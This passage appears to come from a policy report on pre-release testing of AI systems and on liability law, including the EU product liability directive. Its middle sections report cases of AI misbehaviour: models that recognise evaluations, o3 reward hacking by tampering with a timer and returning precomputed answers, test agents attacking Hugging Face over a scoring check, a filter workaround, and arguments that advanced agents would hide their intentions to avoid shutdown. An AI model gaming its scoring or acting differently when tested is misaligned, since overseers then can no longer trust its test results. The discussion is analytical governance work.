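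A hiring tool that adjusts its scores each month using the latest applications needs no new assessment if the adjustments stay within limits that the provider has documented. If the provider replaces the tool's language model with a newer one, the tool probably does need a new assessment, unless the original documents covered the replacement. The provider is the first to judge whether a change requires a new assessment, and it has a reason to call the change minor.

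### What a clean record can prove

Even a provider that tests honestly can prove only so much. Suppose a system fails at random with probability p on each action. The chance that it completes n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can reasonably rule out, a statistician sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AI. The table extends the calculation to an agent that takes a million actions a day.

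| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1 |

An agent that passed three million tests without an error could therefore still fail about once a day. That rate would be acceptable if each failure were a misfiled invoice, but not if it were a wrongly deleted database.

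Three million tests may be affordable if software can run and score them, since they would cost $30,000 at one cent each. If a person had to spend five minutes judging each result, the judging would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the result is a new system with no test record. Even an update that the AI Act treats as minor may make the earlier results unreliable.

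Existing tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. If a model refuses all of them, the tester can conclude only that it complies with fewer than about one in 174 such requests. A model that complied with one in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common failures but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

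Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. If a team of experts can break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as far, if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. The team's success rates here are illustrative. To learn the real rates, a developer would have to try the team on models it already knew to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

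Developers also want to know how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. A classic method estimates this from the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If 10,000 test runs produce 20 such kinds, the chance that the next run reveals a new one is roughly 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Its upper limit on the chance remains valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough. With a simpler method, a developer that kept checking might stop when the estimate happened to be too low.

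A regulator could write such a rule into law by setting the limit and the level of confidence. The regulator would also need to define a failure, because unless the developer counts only serious cases, the calculation gives a new way to misprint a date the same weight as a new way to delete a database.

### Why the real risk can be higher

The bound of 3 ÷ n assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often come in families with similar wording, so a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. A set of 520 prompts in families of 25 provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts if the results within each family have a slight correlation of 0.1. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.6% to about 2%, though Kaur warns that the conversion is approximate.

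It also matters whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would need that number because they receive individual responses. Repetition matters for agents too, because one that completes a task correctly 97% of the time will succeed ten times in a row only 74% of the time, if each attempt is independent.

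The bound can become useless when conditions change. Suppose an invoice-processing agent passes three million tests on invoices in English and French, but always misreads the amounts on Hungarian ones. The bound will no longer apply if the company opens an office in Budapest and the agent starts processing Hungarian invoices. Kaur compared two sets of safety prompts with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The comparison covered ordinary use, so it did not measure how closely the test prompts resemble those of real attackers.

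Li and colleagues' method can correct for differences between tests and real use that the developer knows about. They also point to a proposal by Williams and colleagues to test each new model on a stream of real users' requests. This would narrow the gap between tests and real use, as on-road testing did for diesel cars. Neither method helps with situations that have not arisen yet.

Attackers search for prompts that make a model fail, rather than choosing them at random. If one prompt in ten million makes a model reveal how to build a weapon, three million random tests will probably miss it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and publish it. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on the attacker's skill, and no number of random tests can establish an upper limit for it.

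### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may learn to detect a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test material as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance. Models have become much more capable since then.

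A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. But if it behaves well only when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence of how it will behave after release. If it recognises 80% of three million tests, the other 600,000 can support a claim of less than one failure in 200,000 actions, provided they resemble real use. That claim is five times weaker than the one the tester believes the results support. If the model recognises every test, the tester learns almost nothing about its behaviour after release. Kaur similarly argues that extra questions add very little information when a single decision to behave well determines every answer.

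Models can also cheat by exploiting the scoring. METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, the model had to make a program run faster. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the timer, which an automatic scorer would have recorded as an excellent result.

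The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also resulted from agents' focus on how they were scored. It complicates the claim that testing takes place before any harm occurs, because the test itself led to the break-in and OpenAI had not released the models involved.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) that future agents trained to plan over long periods in pursuit of a reward cannot be tested safely if they are capable enough. Such an agent would have reason to secure its reward by preventing people from interfering. It would also have reason to hide this during a test, because revealing it would get the agent switched off or retrained.

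A tester can then give the agent a real chance to escape human control, which is dangerous because the agent might take it, or a fake chance, which is uninformative if the agent can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should forbid developers from building such agents and should control the resources needed to build them. Hadfield is a co-author, and she therefore supports licensed testing for many AI systems and a ban on these agents.

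Research on AI control offers a partial reply. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues accept that a model might be working against its developer and test the safeguards around it instead. A team of people plans how a hostile model would slip harmful code past the monitors, and the developers check whether the monitors catch it. The result does not depend on the model revealing its intentions, but it assumes that the team is at least as good at deception as the model. Cohen and colleagues expect that assumption to fail.

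Critics can also question whether the argument applies to current models. The argument assumes an agent that nearly always recognises a fake opportunity and that cares about reward long after the test. Today's agents make mistakes about their surroundings and their interests, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face over a check that did not exist. Their tests were highly informative but also harmful, so the incident supports the warning about dangerous tests more than the one about uninformative tests. A ban is hard to justify for the agents companies sell now, but the argument gives regulators a reason to decide in advance which capabilities would make further testing too risky.

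### Private regulators judged on results

If developers should not test their own systems and governments lack the expertise, a third party could run the tests. *Regulatory Markets* develops Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal for private regulators that pursue outcomes set by government. The government would license and audit these regulators, and could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Each AI company would have to hire a private regulator but could switch to another.

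For driverless cars, the target might be a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might analyse data from every vehicle to find risky behaviour, while another relied on track tests. They would compete on cost and convenience, but not on safety, because the government would hold both to the same accident rate. A firm with a cheaper or more accurate test could make money from it, which would draw private investment into better testing.

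Hadfield and Clark also describe how this would work for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A group of government experts would license testing firms that could give "high confidence" that a model resists the best known attempts to misuse it. The design is limited here because the government can't usefully compare regulators' records, as it can by counting car accidents. Every regulator will have a perfect record on biological attacks until a disaster happens under one of them, so the government has to judge the quality of their tests, which takes expertise the design assumes it lacks.

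Private regulators may also become too close to the companies that choose and pay them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a related proposal, predicts that many of the regulators' experts would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. It suggests making staff sell such shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards, and limiting their proportion of the staff. Those rules address personal conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still depend on its clients for income.

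### Voluntary testing and the bills in Washington

The United States has no compulsory test for powerful models. Perez traces the current voluntary testing to August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with a government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026, the agreements also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. Executive Order 14,409, published in June 2026, left testing voluntary. Its section on advanced models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before a company develops a new model.

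Events that month showed what such a system lacks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that diverted risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using the model, citing a demonstrated way around the filters. It never published the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It restored worldwide access on 1 July, after training a new filter to block the workaround. Also that June, OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request, under protest.

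The government could therefore stop a release even though no test was compulsory, but neither company had a published standard to meet. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process, but disputed that this case justified a block.

Several proposals would create such a process. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators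 were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Registration is a weaker check than the licence Hadfield and Clark propose, because a licensing authority first decides whether a firm is competent.

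An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator that found one on the first day of a month-long assessment could wait until the month was over to report it.

An AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

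A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders like the one in June. But a test before release can usually show only what a model is capable of. Whether harm is imminent depends on who will use the model and when, which nobody knows before release. A judge who took "imminent" literally might have to wait until the model was already in use. Hashim calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Its head of federal affairs said that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft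 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | The provider | The provider; authorities can act after sale |
| Regulatory markets | A licensed private regulator that the developer chooses | The private regulator, if its rules allow |
| US voluntary agreements | A government institute, with the developer's consent | Nobody under the agreements themselves |
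| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A court, at the Commerce Department's request |

Any requirement that AI models be approved before release would probably face a legal challenge in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses whether such a requirement would restrict free speech under the First Amendment, and how far existing law on government agencies would support it.

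### Who chooses and pays the tester

None of these arrangements yet has a numerical pass mark for rare, serious failures. Under the AI Act, the provider declares its own level of accuracy. The American proposals describe harms that would justify blocking a model, but not how many tests a developer must run or how confident the evaluator must be. A legislature could set both without understanding how the model works. For example, it could require 95% confidence that a payments agent makes fewer than one unauthorised transfer in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 tests without an unauthorised transfer.

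The tester's independence matters as much as the number. There is good evidence on independence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the state's regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.

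Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Anthropic's condition that payment must not depend on the results would not achieve this by itself, because a developer could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with AI, since few organisations can test the most powerful models. Repeating a sample of the tests would be easier, as long as the second team had the same access to the model as the first.

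## Strict liability: the EU's new product law and the record of hazardous industries

Strict liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if no regulator checks its tests. On 9 December 2026, a new EU law is due to extend this kind of liability to software, including AI systems. It covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not most financial losses or unfair decisions, which are the harms many AI systems are most likely to cause. American experience with toxic chemicals and leaking fuel tanks suggests that liability also does little to restrain companies that cannot pay.

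### Who has to pay under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small businesses, lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. Under the new law, software is a product whether customers install it on a device or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

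Suppose a household robot made in South Korea, running an AI model from an American developer, knocks over an elderly man in Cologne. He can claim from the robot's manufacturer, and also from the developer if a defect in the model made the robot defective. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim from the importer too. He can recover the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if he cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

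A company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. So is a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others. This could include a firm that retrains a model it bought for a new purpose. A business that only uses an AI system is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes in them under the ordinary rules.

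The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

Information is not a product either, so the publisher of an e-book is not liable under the directive for a dangerous recipe. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine is unsafe software or has only supplied information. A federal judge in Florida considered a similar question in a mother's lawsuit over her son's death against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025, the judge let her product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it.

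### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including foreseeable misuse, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that nobody had programmed an agent to do what it did.

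This liability is still narrower than it sounds, because it requires a defect. If a child runs out from behind a van and no car could have stopped in time, a driverless car that hits the child may have been as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Its maker would then owe nothing. Under the strictest form of liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, the injured person does not have to show that anything was defective.

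Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, the court must consider any failure to do so. The same reasoning should apply to a separately sold device for shutting down a machine, so a device that gave only nominal control could be defective for that reason alone.

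A security weakness can also be a defect, and the manufacturer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploited it. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

### What the injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would often be impossible with an AI system whose records only the developer holds. A claimant who presents a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand where this is proportionate. The court must also presume some facts:

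| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
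| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The last row could matter most for AI, because the preamble lists machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty. Under the preamble, claimants also should not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case hard to prove.

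Under the rule on broken safety requirements, a court could presume that a high-risk machine was defective if it lacked the stop procedure required by Article 14 of the AI Act and injured someone in a way that a stop was meant to prevent. According to the preamble, the same goes for a product without the logging functions that the law requires. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, which also delays this help for claimants.

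### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Covered |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property with at least some private use | Yes, but not to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Only if nobody uses the data for work |
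| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Lost money without any injury or damage | No |
| Discrimination or invasion of privacy | No |

The directive does not cover the loss when an agent makes 1,000 wrong changes to a company's customer database, or when a purchasing agent wastes €300,000 of its owner's money. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A business that bought such an agent would have to rely on its contract with the seller. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about banking, noting that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its brand liable for harm to people, not for lost money.

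The exclusion of discrimination matters even more for the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk. A hiring tool that rejects women or a credit-scoring system that gives immigrants lower scores rarely injures anyone physically. The people treated unfairly may have claims under discrimination or data protection law, but not under this directive.

Where the directive does apply, neither a contract nor national law may cap the compensation. The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, so people can claim for small losses. They must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

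### Defences for a company that controls its software

A company can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This would have protected OpenAI from liability for the July 2026 attack, because it was testing unreleased models. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation anyway, because companies cannot claim under the law.

Makers of ordinary goods can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is much weaker for software. A manufacturer that can still update its product remains liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can seldom argue that the model had left its control.

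The most important defence for AI may be the "development risk" defence, which excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers will probably try to use it, because they often can't explain or predict what their models do. But the test is what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not what the company knew. The test also applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers find a way to detect a flaw a year after a model's release, a developer that can still update the model may lose the defence from then on.

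### Where national law stands

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, listed three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage, and five with no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

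A person injured in a country that misses the deadline will normally have to rely on the older national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Courts must interpret the older law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive leaves few choices to national governments, but it lets them decide whether to allow the development risk defence, which exempts manufacturers from liability for flaws that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

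The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An AI system already on sale by then stays under the old law unless a major update or the system's own learning changes it substantially.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people suing a company for carelessness, but would not have created strict liability. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that the carelessness had caused the AI system's output. It could have helped the rejected job applicants whom the product law leaves out.

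*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. One question in the dispute is who should pay for harm that agents cause during testing, before their developer sells them, and the attack on Hugging Face makes this question hard to dismiss. Jahangir (2026) discussed it in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who sees gaps left by the withdrawal.

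### Shavell's model of a company that pays

The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard account of how liability prevents accidents. In his model, a company decides how much to spend on care, x, knowing that more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If it must pay for the whole harm, h, it will try to minimise:

total expected cost = x + p(x) × h

A company that is strictly liable for the harm its products cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The regulator doesn't have to know which precautions those are.

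Suppose a safeguard costs €2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents an average of €4 million of harm a year (4% of €100 million), so a company that would have to pay the €100 million will buy it.

A company with only €20 million in assets cannot lose more than €20 million. The safeguard is therefore worth 4% × €20 million = €0.8 million to that company, which will not spend €2 million on it. Economists call such a company "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term for someone who cannot pay in full what a court awards. In this example, any company with less than €50 million in assets would do without the safeguard.

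The incentive also shrinks if some harms never lead to payment. Victims may not know what injured them, may be unable to prove it, or may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The safeguard's value to the company then becomes:

fall in the yearly chance of harm × share of harms it pays for × the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller

| Company's assets | Share of harms it pays for | Yearly value of the safeguard | Buys it for €2 million? |
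|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million or more | All | €4 million | Yes |
| €100 million or more | 40% | €1.6 million | No |
| €50 million | All | €2 million | Indifferent |
| €20 million | All | €0.8 million | No |
| €20 million | 40% | €0.32 million | No |

The table leaves out the company's other reasons to avoid accidents, such as protecting its reputation, which might change the decision in a close case. It also assumes that the company knows the risk. If the company believed that the safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, the safeguard would appear to be worth only €0.4 million, even if the company had unlimited assets.

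A company short of money may also take on work it should leave alone. Without the safeguard, the company with €20 million would pay an average of €1 million a year for accidents that cost €5 million. It will gain from any service that earns more than €1 million a year before those payments, even if the service does more harm than good. Shavell (2005) considers requiring anyone doing a risky activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out companies that can't pay, but also small ones that would have been careful.

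Strict liability is not always better than a negligence rule, under which a careful company owes nothing. In the example, if buying the safeguard is enough to count as careful, a company under negligence escapes all liability by buying it, and will do so if it has more than €40 million in assets. Under strict liability, it will buy the safeguard only if it has more than €50 million, because it still pays for the accidents that happen despite the safeguard. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that, in at least one case they model, the result for society under negligence can be worse than, equal to or better than the result under strict liability.

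Negligence has its own weakness, because a careful company has no reason to consider the accidents its safeguards don't prevent. In the example, those accidents cost an average of €1 million a year. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for them will withdraw a service worth less than that. A negligence rule would also require courts to work out which safeguards a careful AI developer would have bought.

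*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability. The largest developers can pay for ordinary accidents, but many companies that build products on their models cannot, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. These limits favour regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together.

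### Small companies, toxic spills and fuel tanks

Companies appear to respond to liability by keeping their assets out of its reach. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts were making it easier for people with slow-developing diseases to sue. They compared changes in the number of small companies across industries that exposed workers to cancer-causing substances to different degrees. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

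A large company can do this by buying a hazardous input from a small supplier, or by placing the work in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. The study shows where companies were founded but doesn't establish whether accidents increased, and small companies may have grown more common in these industries for other reasons. But oil companies and shippers behaved similarly in 1990, when the US Congress was about to remove the effective limits on liability for oil spills. In July of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at least one international oil company had begun to shift ownership of some of its oil elsewhere.

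In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Anna Alberini and David Austin used federal records of toxic spills to compare American states that made polluters strictly liable for clean-up with states that required proof of negligence. Their model allowed for the possibility that states adopt strict liability because of their spill problems, which would otherwise make the law appear to cause spills. The number of spills closely followed the amount of manufacturing in negligence states, but small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of spills under strict liability, which suggests that larger firms had passed risky work to them.

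This suggests that part of strict liability's effect was to change who spilled the chemicals, and the new spillers were less able to pay for the damage. It does not show that strict liability made pollution worse overall.

Insurance can correct this if the law requires it and the insurer charges according to risk. The company with €20 million in assets would not choose to insure itself for €100 million, because a fair premium would be €5 million a year and it expects to pay only €1 million without insurance. If the law makes it insure, the safeguard costs €2 million but saves €4 million by cutting the fair premium to €1 million. The saving disappears if the insurer charges every company the same.

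Underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations provide a test of this. Leaks contaminate drinking water, and federal law requires the owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds that met this requirement for them, and usually charged the same whatever the condition of the tank. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compares the states' programmes. It argues that penalties after a leak fail because small owners go bankrupt, and that rules on equipment fail because there are too few inspectors, while compulsory private insurance can avoid both problems.

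The best figures come from a related study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which followed individual petrol stations over 14 years. During that period, Michigan ended its public fund and owners had to buy private insurance, which was more expensive for tanks that were more likely to leak. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years, because owners closed or replaced old tanks.

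This is encouraging for liability backed by insurance, but fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure. They are numerous and similar, they leak often enough to produce statistics, and an insurer can ask how old a tank is and what it is made of. An insurer has much less information for judging risk when a new AI model replaces the previous one within months.

Under the EU directive, a developer cannot escape liability by selling a defective model through a small company, because the victim can claim from both. But the developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the small company's design or instructions. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If everyone liable is insolvent, countries may, but need not, compensate victims through a special fund, preferably without public money.

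### Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would then be liable for harm that results from that danger, however careful they had been.

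His main objection to negligence is that a claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. With advanced AI, nobody may know a precaution that works. A careful developer could then release a dangerous system and owe nothing, although the best precaution would have been to wait.

Strict liability alone would not deal with a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it, or that left no functioning courts. Weil proposes that courts charge for this risk in advance, by awarding punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when a system causes a smaller accident of a related kind. The amount should reflect the uninsurable risk that the developer took:

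punitive damages = expected cost of the uninsurable disaster ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million. If the same weakness has a one in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, the court would have to add $10 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.01) to the damages for that accident. A developer that expected such an award would treat the risk of the disaster as its own cost before releasing the model.

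The size of the award makes the proposal hard to carry out. It is 1,000 times the compensation, whereas the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the developer would pay $90 million, and would consider less than 1% of the disaster's expected cost when deciding whether to release the model. Even if courts allowed the full award, a developer without $10 billion would again be judgment proof. To address this, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required amount depending on how dangerous the system's capabilities are.

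A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it chose one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the award would fall to $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil acknowledges that the proposal fails altogether if no smaller accident happens first.

Economists can object to strict liability itself because developers do not collect all the benefits of AI. If a medical model saves lives worth far more than its price, but the developer must pay for every injury it causes, the developer may withdraw it even though it does more good than harm. This worry is reasonable for medical tools and scientific software, but less persuasive for an agent that can break into other companies' computers, because the people it harms are not the developer's customers and get little in return.

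Coglianese and Crum's concern that liability is hard to enforce for a product with so many uses also applies to strict liability. A model may contribute to a harm along with a user's instructions, another company's software and a criminal's intentions. Strict liability makes it unnecessary to show that the developer was careless, but the parties can still dispute whether the model caused the harm.

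These objections are weaker against strict liability for ordinary AI accidents than against the punitive damages. Courts already apply strict liability to other dangerous activities, and they would only need to calculate harm that has already happened.

### Proposals in the United States

No federal law makes American AI developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, so claimants depend mostly on state law and on courts' willingness to treat software as a product. Two proposals from 2025 would have gone further. One, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Like the EU directive, it bases liability mainly on defects.

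A bill in the Rhode Island Senate, S 358, came closer to Weil's idea. It would make developers of advanced models liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would be a civil wrong when done by a person. Developers would be liable even if they had taken care. The Senate draft of September 2026 is milder because it imposes a duty of care, under which a careful company normally has nothing to pay.

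The idea has some support in the industry. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have sought the option to exclude AI risk from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. A company whose policy contains such a clause may have only its own assets to cover a strict liability claim.

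Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began offering, through the Lloyd's of London market, a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers cover to those that pass. These products resemble the fuel tank insurance that worked in Michigan, because the insurer examines the system before setting the price.

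The amounts are small compared with the harms that worry legislators. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source told the paper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that Anthropic's draft safety bill sets as a threshold for blocking a model.

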